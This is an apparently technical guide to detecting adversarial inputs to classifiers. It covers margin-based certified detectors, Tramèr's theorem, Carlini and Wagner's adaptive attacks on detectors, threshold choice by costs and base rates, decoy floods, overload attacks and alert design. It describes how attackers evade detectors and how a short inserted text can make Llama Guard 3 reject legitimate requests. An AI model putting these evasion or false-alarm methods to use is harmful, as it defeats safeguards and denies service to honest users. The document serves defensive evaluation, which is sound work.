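A classifier's margin on an input is its highest class score minus the second highest. A small margin is a natural warning sign, since a slight change to the input could make the second class score highest. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, worked out when this sign can give a guarantee.

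Their argument requires a limit on how fast the scores can change. Suppose that changing the input by some distance never moves the list of scores by more than L times that distance, where L is called the Lipschitz constant. Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each value.

Now suppose an attacker turns a "dog" into a "cat" with a change of size at most ε. Before the change, the dog score led the cat score by at least the original picture's margin, q(x). Afterwards, the cat score leads by at least the altered picture's margin, q(x′). The difference between the two scores has therefore moved by at least q(x) + q(x′). Since a difference between two scores can move by at most √2 times as much as the whole list, we get

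$$q(x) + q(x') \le \sqrt{2}\,L\,\epsilon$$

The defender doesn't know q(x), but it can't be negative, so q(x′) is at most √2Lε. A detector that rejects every input whose margin is at or below this value will catch every successful attack within the budget, whatever method produced it. With L = 1 and ε = 0.5, the cut-off is about 0.71. A picture whose top two scores are 2.1 and 1.6 has a margin of 0.5 and is rejected, while one with scores of 3.0 and 1.6 has a margin of 1.4 and is accepted.

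A useful value of L is hard to find. Some networks are designed to keep L at 1, but this tends to reduce accuracy. For ordinary networks, the provable values of L are far too large to be useful. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimate L separately for each input by running their own attack on it, with changes no larger than ε, and measuring how far the margin of its current label falls.

In the simpler of their two detectors, most of the formula then cancels. Let z be the input and z′ the version after the defender's attack, with both margins measured for the label of z. The estimate is

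$$L' = \frac{q(z) - q(z')}{\sqrt{2}\,\epsilon}$$

and the rejection rule q(z) + q(z′) ≤ √2L′ε becomes q(z) + q(z′) ≤ q(z) − q(z′), or simply q(z′) ≤ 0. In other words, the detector flags an input if the defender's own attack can take away its label.

If somebody altered a picture within the budget, the original lies within the same distance and has a different label, so a perfect search around the altered picture would always find a label change. But the search also finds label changes around ordinary pictures that lie near a boundary, and these pictures become the false positives.

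The other detector adds a step in which it moves the input towards a nearby point where the classifier gives the same label with much higher confidence, then measures the distance to that point. Inputs near a boundary tend to have farther to go. Zhang and colleagues tested this version on 500 ImageNet pictures with ViT-B/16, a widely used image classifier, and a budget of 0.1. It caught 100% of attacks and flagged 3.6% of ordinary pictures, while an earlier detector, A²D, caught 89.5% and flagged 11.2%.

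False positives rise quickly with the budget:

| Classifier and pictures | Budget 0.1 | Budget 0.3 | Budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 3.6% | 8.2% | 15.4% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 9.4% | 23.7% | 32.8% |
| Standard VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 29.9% | 75.8% | 93.6% |
| VGG16 after adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 7.6% | 20.0% | 32.2% |
| SortNet (known L), CIFAR-10 | 10.5% | 31.5% | 58.5% |

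The true positive rate was at least 99% in every case. The first four rows use the detector with the extra step, and the SortNet row uses the fully guaranteed rule.

At a budget of 0.5, the detector rejects 93.6% of the ordinary pictures that the standard CIFAR-10 classifier receives, because an attack of that size can change the label of almost every picture. Adversarial training, which trains the classifier on altered pictures as well, moves ordinary pictures away from the boundaries and cuts the rate to 32.2%. But it gives up one of the method's attractions, that it works on an existing classifier without retraining.

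### What the certificate covers

Only the SortNet row has a guarantee for every attack within the budget. For the other classifiers, the guarantee holds for an individual attack only if the estimate of L was high enough, as it was for 63.0% of the successful attacks on ViT-B/16 at a budget of 0.1. The detector also caught the remaining 37%, but there was no proof that it would.

The operator can't tell which flags belong to the 63%, because checking the condition requires the unaltered original, which the researchers had but a deployed system lacks. The percentage describes a laboratory test, so the operator can't use it to label a live warning.

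The guarantee also protects only against missed attacks, so a flag may still be wrong, and the classifier may still make an ordinary mistake on an input that passes. Nor does it cover attacks beyond the budget, which is small. If every value in an ImageNet picture of the usual size changes by one 8-bit step, as in the panda picture, the total distance is about 1.5 (on a scale where each value runs from 0 to 1). That is 15 times the budget at which the detector achieved its best result.

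A sticker is much further outside. If it covers 1% of the picture and changes each value there by half the range, the distance is about 19. Zhang and colleagues list stickers on traffic signs among the threats that their distance measure covers. The measure can be applied to a sticker, but none of the budgets they tested would include a change that large.

### Why many detection claims looked implausible

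Tramèr (2022) showed in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that noticing an attack is nearly as hard as classifying the picture correctly despite it.

A system that either labels a picture or rejects it is robust on that picture at distance ε if it labels the original correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either gives the correct label or rejects. Tramèr proved that anyone with such a system can build a classifier that never rejects and still labels every altered version within ε/2 correctly.

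The new classifier first runs the system on the picture. If the system returns a label, the classifier outputs it. If the system rejects the picture, the classifier searches all pictures within ε/2 of it for one that the system accepts, and outputs the system's label for that picture.

The search always finds a picture that the system accepts, because the system accepts the original, which is within ε/2 of the altered picture. The picture it finds must also have the right label. That picture is within ε/2 of the altered one, which is within ε/2 of the original, so it is within ε of the original. The system correctly labels every picture it accepts at that distance. The same reasoning appears in the theory of error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

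Nobody can run this classifier in practice because it would have to search an enormous number of pictures, but the theorem lets us compare a claim about detection with what is known about classification. Tramèr did this for 14 published detectors. Where a paper did not report robustness directly, he subtracted the false positive rate, the share of missed attacks and the classifier's ordinary error rate from 100%.

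For example, Raghuram and colleagues reported a CIFAR-10 detector with at most 20% false positives and 19% missed attacks at distance 4, on a classifier with 5% ordinary errors. Subtracting these three rates from 100% leaves at least 56%, so by the theorem the detector implies a classifier that labels at least 56% of pictures correctly under any attack up to distance 2. The best classifier Tramèr knew of labeled 10% correctly. For handwritten digits, the same detector supposedly withstood changes of up to 8.9, which is more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest example of a different digit. With changes that large, an attacker could often replace a 3 with a genuine 8.

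In 12 of the 14 cases, the claims implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed. This doesn't prove the claims false, since unlimited searching might produce such a classifier. Tramèr considered this unlikely, because the evidence suggested that classifiers lacked training data more than computing power, and the search adds no data. A simpler explanation was that most of the papers had tested their detectors only on a fixed set of attacks and treated the results as a measure of robustness against all attacks. Other researchers later broke many of the detectors. A comparison made today would need current classifiers, since Tramèr's figures for the best ones date from 2022 or earlier.

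The detectors of Zhang and colleagues pass this check. The standard CIFAR-10 system has 93.6% false positives at a budget of 0.5, so it implies a classifier that is robust on at most 6.4% of pictures at a budget of 0.25, which is unsurprising. The high number of false positives reflects the difficulty that the theorem describes.

Under the theorem, a detector can still cover twice the distance that an equally robust classifier covers, and it can run quickly where the corresponding classifier cannot run at all. Tramèr found the advantage in distance in systems with proven guarantees. The best provable classifier for CIFAR-10 was right on 39% of pictures when each pixel value could change by up to 4 steps out of 255, and a provable detector reached 37% with changes of up to 8 steps.

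The theorem also concerns the worst possible attack, so a detector that stops most people with downloaded attack software is still worth having, as long as nobody mistakes this for protection against an expert. The proof requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, so it does not apply to patches measured by the number of neighbouring pixels they cover, or to physical changes such as wearing a wig.

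### Attacking the detector as well

Carlini and Wagner had shown the weakness in 2017 by attacking ten detectors from seven recent papers. They considered three kinds of attacker: one who doesn't know there is a detector, one who knows its type but not its parameters, and one who knows everything. Six of the ten detectors were much less effective than their designers believed, even against the attacker who didn't know about them.

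All ten detectors failed against the attacker who knew everything about the classifier and the detector. This attacker treats the two as one system and searches for an alteration that fools both. For example, Grosse and colleagues had proposed giving the classifier an extra class for adversarial inputs. In the re-test, this caught 98.5% of altered digits from an attacker who ignored it. An attacker who took it into account succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger than before. Keeping the classifier and detector secret helped little, because an attacker could train substitutes for both.

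One detector held up better than the others. It runs the classifier many times with random parts switched off and flags the picture if the answers vary. It caught 60% of the pictures in Carlini and Wagner's first attempt to evade it, but they worked out why the attack had failed, changed it, and then fooled the detector 98% of the time. The changes to CIFAR-10 pictures had to be about five times larger than without the detector, but people still could not see them. If they had stopped after the first attempt, the detector would have looked fairly robust. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence that a detector is robust, unless the people who designed the attack understood the defence and tried hard to get around it.

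Two evaluations from 2026 apply these lessons. Besides standard attacks, Zhang and colleagues tried one that seeks the largest possible margin in the wrong class, so that the altered picture doesn't look like a borderline case. On ImageNet with a budget of 0.1, their simpler detector caught 87.4% of these pictures, and the one with an extra step caught 99.0%. On CIFAR-10 with the same budget, both detectors still caught all of them, but the share of attacks with a formal guarantee fell from 75% to 8.5% for the detector with the extra step. A more careful estimate of L brought this share back to 77.5%, but it took more computing time and produced slightly more false positives.

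This was a fair test of the margin rule, but it did not directly target the defender's search. In practice, the detector relies on that search finding a label change within only ten steps. An attacker might look for altered pictures that have a label change nearby which such a short search misses.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far report less favorable results. They attacked the classifier and verifier together, included attack methods that were not used to train the verifier, and repeated the tests with three independently trained models. At a false positive rate of 1% on CIFAR-10, the verifier caught 21.5% of the attacks that produced the intended wrong class. At a rate of 5%, it caught 38.8%. These attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

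When they instead limited the overall size of the change to a distance of 3.0, the verifier caught only 1.4% of the altered pictures at a false positive rate of 1%. At a false positive rate of 5% it caught 2.7%, so it flagged altered pictures less often than ordinary ones. Training against one kind of change had given almost no protection against the other. On STL-10, a collection with larger pictures, the verifier caught more attacks of the second kind (47.2%) than of the first (29.0%).

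The 100% and 21.5% figures don't show that one detector is five times better, because the two tests limited changes to the pictures differently. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8 steps gives an overall distance of about 1.7, more than three times the largest budget in the table above. When Zhang and colleagues limited the change to each value, as Vashagh and Razavi-Far did, their detector flagged 90.5% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures at 2 steps.

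### Questions to ask about a detection rate

Someone who has to buy or approve a detector will usually see a single impressive percentage. These questions help to judge it:

- How many ordinary inputs did the detector flag at the same threshold? An AUC doesn't answer this. On photographs of house numbers, Vashagh and Razavi-Far measured an AUC of 71.5% under one attack, but the verifier caught only 1.6% of altered pictures at a false positive rate of 1%. Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting at least the true positive rate at that level. When attacks are rare, even 1% may be too many false flags.
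- Did anyone attack the detector itself, and how good was the attack? Ask how often it fooled the classifier with the detector switched off. An attack that rarely works there can't show much about the detector.
- What changes could the attacker make? A budget of 0.1 or 0.5 means little until somebody translates it into visible changes to the inputs that the system will receive. If the real attackers use stickers, masks or cropped pictures, the test should include them.
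- Which inputs counted as attacks? In the VisionGuard tests, Kantaros and colleagues also counted altered pictures that failed to fool the classifier, as well as ordinary pictures that it got wrong. That may suit someone who wants to catch every kind of doubtful answer, but the result is not a detection rate for successful attacks.
- How many successful attacks did the test contain? In one of the ImageNet tests by Zhang and colleagues, a standard attack with a budget of 0.1 changed the label of only 4.7% of pictures. Out of 500 pictures, that would be about 24. A detector that catches 24 attacks out of 24 could still miss about 12% in the long run.
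- Where did the ordinary inputs come from? A false positive rate measured on a public collection may not hold for a hospital's own scanner or a car's camera at night. The buyer can measure this without any attacks, by running the detector on a few weeks of normal traffic.
- Does the flag arrive in time? On the graphics card that Zhang and colleagues used, their detector with the extra step took about 0.42 seconds per ImageNet picture. A camera that takes 20 images a second leaves 0.05 seconds for each.

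## When to raise a warning: error costs, base rates and deliberate false alarms

Detection rates alone aren't enough to decide where to set a detector's threshold. The same detector's warnings may be well worth acting on at a bank and useless on a comment page, because the two differ in how much harm errors do and how common attacks are.

### The cost of acting and the cost of diverting

The basic rule comes from work on classifiers that may refuse to answer, which Chow analysed in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). As *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) summarises it, the classifier should refuse when the expected cost of its best label exceeds the cost of refusing. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two classes. If a wrong label costs 1 and a refusal costs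 0.2, the classifier should answer only when it is more than 80% sure of one class, and how far its confidence exceeds 80% does not affect the decision.

To use the rule against attacks, we have to consider that some errors are much worse than others and that a refusal doesn't always prevent the harm. Suppose a payment service checks customers' faces. Let p be the probability that accepting a particular face would let a harmful attack through, and H the harm that would follow. The service can instead divert the input, for example by telephoning the customer, at a cost of R. A thief may still convince the caller that he is the customer, so let r be the share of the harm that remains when the service diverts the input.

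Accepting the face costs pH on average. Diverting it costs R for certain, plus prH. Diverting is therefore cheaper when

$$pH > R + prH \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{R}{H(1-r)}$$

With illustrative values of R = 2 dollars, H = 5,000 dollars and r = 0.2, the threshold is 2/4,000, or 0.05%. The service should therefore telephone even a customer who is 99.9% likely to be honest, because the remaining 0.1% chance of dishonesty is above the threshold.

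Estimating p is the hard part, because a detector's score, like a classifier's confidence, is usually not a real probability. p also excludes attacks that would do no harm, such as a sticker that hides a stop sign in a few images while the car's tracker keeps the sign on record. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues, who showed that Chow's rule performs badly when the probability estimates are far off, and who proposed separate thresholds for different classes.

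Another reason to use separate thresholds here is that H depends on the label. A false "match" opens the account to a thief, while a false "no match" leaves it shut and annoys the customer. The service can therefore be much more suspicious of a "match".

### Mostly false flags that are still worth acting on

Suppose the service checks one million faces a day and 100 of them are adversarial, a base rate of 0.01%. Its detector catches all 100 and wrongly flags 3.6% of ordinary inputs, as the previous section's detector did in its best test on ImageNet pictures. It therefore raises about 36,100 flags a day, of which about 36,000 are false. Its precision, the share of flagged inputs that are adversarial, is 100 in 36,100, or 0.28%.

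If 10% of the inputs were adversarial, the same detector would produce 100,000 correct flags and 32,400 false ones, for a precision of 75.5%.

People who look only at a detector's error rates tend to overlook how common attacks are, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) retells an example by the security researcher Stefan Axelsson, in which one person in 10,000 has a disease and a test wrongly gives 1% of healthy people a positive result. Even if the test never misses a case, only about 1% of those who test positive are ill. The paper's detector, which looked for malicious commands among the huge number that computers execute, produced far more false positives than the researchers expected. They only later traced this to the base rate.

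The detector's precision of 0.28% is more than five times the threshold of 0.05%, so its flags are worth acting on even though 99.7% of them are wrong. Telephoning all 36,100 flagged customers costs about 72,000 dollars a day and prevents 400,000 dollars of harm (100 attacks, at 4,000 dollars saved on each). Telephoning all million customers would prevent the same harm but cost 2 million dollars, so the detector saves money by reducing the number of calls. Calling the flagged customers would stop being worthwhile only if the number of attacks fell to about 18 a day.

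The same reasoning shows how low a false positive rate has to be. Axelsson argued in 2000 that detecting intruders in computer networks requires a low one, and *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) complains that there is still no clear understanding of what "low" means. If b is the base rate and t the true positive rate, then acting on every flag pays when

$$\text{false positive rate} < t\,\frac{b}{1-b}\left(\frac{H(1-r)}{R}-1\right)$$

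The limit is about 20% for the payment service, but it would be 0.19% if each attack did only 50 dollars of harm, so no single limit can be right for both cases.

Designers often pick a fixed limit on false flags anyway. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) describes a detector with a threshold set to flag at most 5% of legitimate inputs, on the grounds that most real inputs are harmless. Such a limit is convenient because the designer can set the threshold from legitimate inputs alone, without guessing what attacks will look like. But 5% is only a quarter of the rate the payment service could profitably accept, and it is about 26 times too high in the 50-dollar case.

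Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026), in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, give a similar example for fraudulent video and voice calls, with a hypothetical defence that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly intervenes in 1% of honest calls. When one call in 100 is an attack, 47.6% of its interventions are justified. That share falls to 8.3% when one call in 1,000 is an attack, and to 0.9% at one in 10,000. At one in 1,000, cutting false interventions by a factor of ten raises the share to 47.4%. The detector's AUC would be the same in the first three cases because it doesn't depend on the base rate.

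Since operators rarely know the base rate precisely, Ho and colleagues recommend reporting precision for a range of plausible base rates. They also suggest checking only high-stakes decisions, such as large transfers. If attackers concentrate on these, the base rate is higher there and a larger share of the flags is correct.

### When there are more flags than anyone can check

The cost rule assumes that the service can make any number of telephone calls at 2 dollars each. At two minutes per call, checking 36,100 flags would take about 1,200 hours of work a day, and the service may not have the staff.

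*Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) handles this situation by capping the share of inputs that the classifier may refuse, since somebody has to process the refused inputs and can only work so fast. Franc and colleagues proved that the best strategy keeps the same form under such a cap. The system refuses the inputs with the highest expected cost of acting on them, up to the limit. They also considered an operator who can't assign a cost to refusal, which is common when the two costs have different units, such as missed cancers and minutes of a radiologist's time. That operator can set a limit on the average risk among the answered inputs and answer as many as possible within it, which again leads to a threshold on expected cost.

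A detector that gives only a yes or a no makes ranking difficult, because all 36,100 flagged inputs look equally suspicious. The solution by Franc and colleagues chooses among tied inputs at random. With 5,000 calls chosen this way, the service would reach about 14 of the 100 attackers. Those calls would still be worth making, because they would cost 10,000 dollars and prevent about 55,000 dollars of harm. A graded score would let the service call the most suspicious cases first. Even without one, the service can improve the ranking by using the size of the payment, so that a flagged payment of 50,000 dollars comes before one of 500.

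### An attacker who chooses the moment

These calculations use a fixed rate of 100 attacks a day, but attackers choose when to attack. An attacker could send nothing for a month and then 3,000 inputs in an hour. The average would still be 100 a day, but it wouldn't describe the quiet days, when every flag is false, or the hour of the attack, when 68% of flags are correct.

The attacker may also wait until the harm is greatest. *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments* (Ghafouri, Abbas et al., 2016) models this as a game between an operator and an attacker who knows the operator's threshold. Its example is a water network in which the attacker can falsify the pressure sensors' readings. The detector checks for a change in these readings, and a lower threshold catches an attack sooner but raises more false alarms. Each hour until the attack is detected,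 it does damage in proportion to the demand for water.

With a threshold fixed for the whole day, the operator did best by accepting a six-hour delay in detection. The attacker's best reply was to begin in the ninth hour, before the peak in demand. The operator's total loss from damage and false alarms was 181.86 in the model's units. When the operator could change the threshold during the day, the best plan was to make the detector very insensitive for the first 11 hours, cut the delay to one hour around the peak, and then allow a three-hour delay. The total loss fell to 138.88. Damage from the worst attack fell from 99 units to 39, while the combined loss from false alarms and threshold changes rose from about 83 to 100.

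In Ghafouri and colleagues' simulation, each change of threshold cost the operator 10 units. When a change cost more than 45 units, a constant threshold was best. The simulation covered a single day with a known pattern of demand, and the attacks that a payment service or a moderation team faces may follow no such pattern. Still, many operators know in advance when an error would do the most harm, such as the day before an election or the hours when a hospital has only one radiologist on duty.

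A low threshold also forces attackers to weaken their attacks if they want to stay unnoticed, as *Game theoretical modelling of network/cybersecurity* (2019) notes. A sensitive detector may therefore prevent harm that does not appear among its flags, which makes its value hard to measure afterwards.

### Log, delay, divert or block

So far the service has had two choices, but most systems can respond in several ways. Each response has a cost R and leaves a share r of the harm. Moving from response i to a stronger response j pays when

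$$p > \frac{R_j - R_i}{H(r_i - r_j)}$$

This table applies the formula to the payment service. The figures for diverting are the same as before, and the others are invented to show the method.

| Response | Cost per input | Share of harm that remains | Worth using when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log the input for later investigation | 0.001 dollars | 99% | 0.002% |
| Delay the payment for an hour | 0.20 dollars | 70% | 0.014% |
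| Divert it to a telephone check | 2 dollars | 20% | 0.072% |
| Block it | 50 dollars | 4% | 6% |

The threshold for diverting has risen from 0.05% to 0.072% because a delay already prevents some of the harm at a tenth of the price. Blocking is expensive because most of the people it affects are honest customers, and some of them will leave.

On a normal day, a flagged input has a 0.28% chance of being adversarial, so the service should telephone. In the hour with 3,000 adversarial inputs, that chance is 68%, so under the same thresholds in the table, it should block.

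With a graded detector, the service has to work out which score corresponds to each threshold. Let L be the number of times more common a score is among adversarial inputs than among ordinary ones. Then

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{b}{1-b} \times L$$

At the usual base rate of 0.01%, a telephone call is worthwhile only for inputs with an L of at least about 7. During the attack the base rate is about 7%, and an L of one hundredth is enough, so the service should check even inputs that look ordinary. Lowering the threshold this far for every input would immediately overwhelm the telephone team. The service can avoid this by lowering the threshold only for inputs that resemble the attack in some other way, such as those from new accounts, and relying on delays for the rest.

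The operator first has to notice that the base rate has changed, and a jump in the number of flags is a clue. An ordinary hour brings about 1,500 flags, and chance variation rarely moves that by more than 100. The hour of the attack would bring nearly 4,400. But the extra flags might also come from a phone model whose camera is new to the detector. Looking closely at 50 of that hour's flagged inputs would probably settle the matter, since about 34 would be attacks if an attack were under way and almost none if the new phone were the cause. Counting flags doesn't reveal a slow attack, because a hundred attacks spread over a day add about four flags an hour, too few to distinguish from chance variation.

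A system can also count flags for each sender, as *BALLAST* (2026) does for industrial control systems. It gives equipment virtual addresses that change over time and that legitimate devices never use, so a message to an unassigned address is almost certainly a probe. A source that collects more than five flags in 60 seconds may send only one message per second, and one that collects more than ten can't send anything for 300 seconds.

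These numbers suit a flag that rarely raises false alarms. With a false positive rate of 3.6%, an honest partner company that submits 100 inputs a minute would exceed five flags in about 15% of minutes. The system's designer therefore has to consider what fraction of a sender's inputs are flagged. Attackers can also change their source address after every block, so the defence slows them down but does not keep them out, as *BALLAST* acknowledges.

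An operator who has tightened the thresholds must eventually relax them. If the operator does so as soon as the flags subside, an attacker can pause until the thresholds are relaxed and then resume. A block that expires automatically, like the one in BALLAST, at least ends even if the operator forgets to lift it.

### When refusing is the best answer

*When Not to Classify* (Miller, Wang and Kesidis, 2017) argues that labelling an altered input correctly sometimes has no value. An attacker may either intercept and alter an image that an honest person sent to the classifier, or submit an altered image from their own collection. In the second case, if only the attacker receives the answer, a correct label benefits nobody else.

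Miller and colleagues also argued that refusing to classify an input can be "the decision with the least consequences". Refusing may reveal less to someone sending inputs to copy the model. It can also lead to a cautious action instead of a drastic one. For example, a machine that obeys spoken commands could go to sleep, a hospital could take a new scan before making a diagnosis, and a car could slow down, pull over and wait for instructions. If the service also has honest users, Miller and colleagues would still classify every input that the detector does not flag, which they consider practical if false detections are rare enough.

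Under the cost rule, their examples have a small R and a small r. A second scan is a minor burden compared with a wrong diagnosis, and it removes most of the danger. The car is a weaker example. Pulling over is safe on a quiet road, but on a bridge or in fast traffic it may do as much harm as the attack would. In that case r is at least 1, and no probability of attack justifies pulling over.

Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, objected that studies of rejection had treated refusing an altered input as harmless. In their example, a car's classifier refuses a slightly altered "speed limit 60" sign, the car doesn't know how to react, and a person has to step in. When they tested a defence called CCAT on handwritten digits, it rejected only 1.82% of unaltered digits and looked robust by the usual measure, which counts any refusal of an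 altered digit as a success. But for 99.30% of the digits, it refused some version in which no pixel had changed by more than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about five of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. An attacker who only wanted the system to stop answering could therefore have succeeded with almost any digit.

To measure this, Chen and colleagues charge for refusals according to the size of the change. In one version the cost is

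$$\text{cost of refusing} = \left(1-\frac{d}{\epsilon}\right)^t$$

where d is the size of the change, ε the perturbation budget, and t a number that sets how quickly the cost falls. A wrong label costs 1. With t = 1 and a budget of 0.4, refusing a change of 0.02 costs 0.95, almost as much as an error, while refusing a change at the limit costs nothing.

They also proved how robust the underlying classifier must be to meet such a requirement. Suppose a system with two classes must correctly label inputs altered by up to a fraction α of the budget, and may refuse inputs altered more than that. One can build it from a classifier that never refuses but resists changes up to (1 + α)/2 of the budget, by refusing inputs close to the boundary between the classes. If the system may refuse any altered input, α is 0 and resisting changes up to half the budget is enough, which agrees with Tramèr's theorem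 in the previous section. If the system must answer correctly for changes up to half the budget, the classifier has to resist changes up to three quarters of it.

The sliding cost assumes that refusing a heavily altered input does little harm. This is reasonable when the alteration has made the picture hard to read, but a self-driving car has to detect a stop sign however many stickers are on it. The cost of refusing also doesn't fall as the alteration grows if the attacker's goal is to cause a refusal.

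### False alarms on purpose

An attacker who wants refusals only has to set off the detector, which is easier than getting a particular wrong label past it. *Notes On The Design Of An Internet Adversary* describes a "Nuisance" adversary, who keeps raising alarms until the administrators ignore them or switch them off, perhaps in preparation for another attack. The *APHRODITE* paper, which presents a system for reducing false alarms in network security, says attackers can also use false positives to exhaust the staff and to hide a real attack.

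An attacker can hide harmful inputs among harmless decoys. Suppose the payment service can make 40,000 calls a day, enough for the usual 36,100 flags, and an attacker adds 40,000 inputs that look suspicious but would do no harm if the service accepted them. The team can now call about only 53% of the 76,100 flags. If it picks them at random, about 47 of the 100 harmful attacks go through without a call, which costs some 190,000 dollars. Anyone who later examined the decoys might conclude that they were failed attacks.

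APHRODITE reduces such alarms by alerting staff only if the website's output is also unusual. A successful attack usually makes the output abnormal. For example, the site may return a database table instead of a normal page. This check would filter out many decoys, provided that a failed or fake attack leaves the output normal. A missing output needs separate handling, because the attack may have stopped the service.

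In other cases, the attacker triggers refusals of other people's inputs. Many chatbots use a safeguard, a classifier that decides whether a request is safe to answer. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2024) showed that a short, harmless-looking piece of text inserted into a user's requests can make a safeguard reject nearly all of them. With such text inserted, Llama Guard 3, an openly available safeguard, rejected over 97% of legitimate requests.

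That result required full access to the safeguard and a way to change the victim's requests, such as a flaw in the victim's software. Someone with that much access could do other damage. But a user whose program crashes will probably look for a bug in the program, while one whose requests are labeled "unsafe" may blame the safeguard. Operators who test a detector for missed attacks should therefore also test how easily someone can make it flag an ordinary input.

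### Inputs that overload the system

An input can also do harm by making a system do unnecessary computation. Many deployed systems run several models in sequence. In a traffic camera, for example, a recogniser first finds the people and vehicles in an image, then passes each vehicle to a model that reads its number plate. The amount of computation therefore depends on how many objects the recogniser finds. *AESOP* (Li, Ji and colleagues, May 2026) showed that slightly altered images can make a recogniser report many objects that aren't there, of whichever type takes the most computation to process.

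They tested this on a traffic system assembled from trained models, with queues between the stages like those in commercial systems. The plate reader ran six times for ten ordinary images and 9,315 times for ten altered ones. The system's speed fell from 0.578 to 0.006 images per second, or about one image every three minutes. Ignoring objects with low confidence scores barely helped, because the recogniser gave the false ones high scores.

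Limiting queue length restored between half and two thirds of the normal speed, but only because the system discarded over 96% of the reported objects. Li and colleagues warn that a real camera would lose the same share of genuine vehicles while its speed looked almost normal. This is a projection, because every image in that test was an attack and nearly everything the queues dropped was false. But the mechanism is plausible, because a full queue drops objects without checking whether they are real.

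The attack halved the speed of an undefended system when only one image in 100 was altered. A filter trained on earlier attacks caught the altered image in three of five trials. In a simulated smart-home system, the attack multiplied the computation by 870 but only doubled the response time, so an operator who rents computing power might first notice it on the bill. These experiments assumed that the attacker had full access to the models. An attacker limited to public information and substitute models increased the computation by a factor of about 4 to 58.

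Slow detectors add to this problem. Some designs run a quick test on every input and a thorough one only on those that look odd. An attacker can then send odd inputs to keep the thorough test busy.

### Limiting what one attacker can use up

All these attacks use up something that honest users share, whether reviewers' time, computing power or space in a queue. The most direct defence is to limit how much any one sender can take. A rate limit restricts how many inputs a sender may submit, and a separate limit can restrict how many are reviewed, so that a sender with 10,000 flagged inputs gets, say, 20 checked and waits for the rest. Attackers can change network addresses easily, so the limits work better if they apply to something harder to replace, such as a verified account. Limits on an address that many people share can also shut out honest users, which may be what the attacker wants.

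An operator can also reserve capacity for the highest-stakes cases. If the payment service keeps 5,000 of its calls for flagged payments above 1,000 dollars, one-dollar decoys can't use them up. To exhaust them, an attacker would have to attempt thousands of large payments, which requires accounts with money in them. But *Game theoretical modelling of network/cybersecurity* warns against spending all investigative effort on high-value targets, because attackers can then strike targets of moderate value without needing to hide. The service should therefore leave some calls for smaller payments, chosen at random, so that no attacker can be sure of escaping a check.

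The system needs a limit on how much computation each input can trigger, to prevent overload. The traffic system could stop after reading 20 number plates in an image. Ten altered images would then cause at most 200 readings instead of 9,315, and they could not push genuine vehicles in other images out of the queue. An image that exceeds the limit would also deserve a flag, though a crowded car park would sometimes cause a false alarm. Li and colleagues propose similar limits for each route through a system, along with monitoring for unusual use of the routes that require the most computation. They didn't test these proposals, and they report that current software for building such systems doesn't support them.

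Finally, the operator has to decide in advance what happens to a flagged input when the queue is full. For the payment service, this decision can be based on the costs in the table above. On a normal day, letting a flagged payment through costs about $14 on average, delaying it costs $10 and blocking it costs $51, so a delay is the best substitute for a telephone call. During the attack, the same choices cost about $3,400, $2,400 and $190, so the service should block the payment.

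## What a warning should say, who should receive it and what the rules require

All the responses in the previous section, from a short delay to a block, depend on the flag reaching the program that carries them out. Even an excellent detector has no effect if its warnings go into a file that this program never reads.

### A label without its flag

Suppose an office building has a gate with a camera. A classifier compares each face with those of the enrolled employees and sends the gate's controller either an employee number or "no match". An engineer adds a detector, which writes its warnings to a log. The detector flags a face that the classifier has matched to employee 4417. The controller still opens the gate, because it receives the same message as it would for a genuine match.

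The quick fix of treating every flagged face as a "no match" would do little damage at the gate, although nobody could tell afterwards whether the system had turned away an attacker or an ordinary stranger. The same fix could be dangerous in a car. Apollo's tracker deletes its record of a stop sign after six misses in a row. If the recogniser reports "nothing there" whenever the detector flags an image, six flagged images in a row would delete that record, as the attacker intended.

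The interface therefore needs a "no answer" state distinct from every class, and each program that receives it needs a defined response. The tracker could count "no answer" as neither a sighting nor a miss and keep the sign on record. It should do this only for a limited time, because otherwise an attacker who can trigger flags could keep a false sign on record indefinitely.

Programs written before the detector existed may miss the warning, because many programs skip fields they don't recognise. One that receives the label "4417" with a new field "suspect: yes" may read the label and ignore the new field. It is safer to remove the label from its usual place, so that an old program fails with an error. The engineer then has to check that the gate stays shut when this happens.

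A program that stores the label should store the flag's identifier with it, so that somebody can trace the entry if an investigation later confirms the attack.

### A record for one flagged face

OWASP's *Input threats*, guidance from a non-profit organisation for software security, lists what an alert should contain. The list includes a unique identifier, the time, the type of threat, its source and severity, the request and the response, and a description of the suspicious behaviour. OWASP also suggests attaching possible next steps. Here is a record along these lines for the gate, with invented values:

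| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Flag and input | Flag 20931; gate 3, image 58213, with a checksum of the original file |
| Time | 7 October 2026, 08:14:07 |
| Label | Withheld |
| Suspicion score | 2.9%, assuming one attack per 10,000 attempts |
| Signal that fired | A second network gives the matched employee only 4% |
| Suspected attack type | Unknown |
| Recommended fallback | Keep the gate shut; a guard compares the person with the badge |
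| Expiry | 08:19:07, after which the person must start a new attempt |
| Versions | Classifier 5.2, detector 1.8 |

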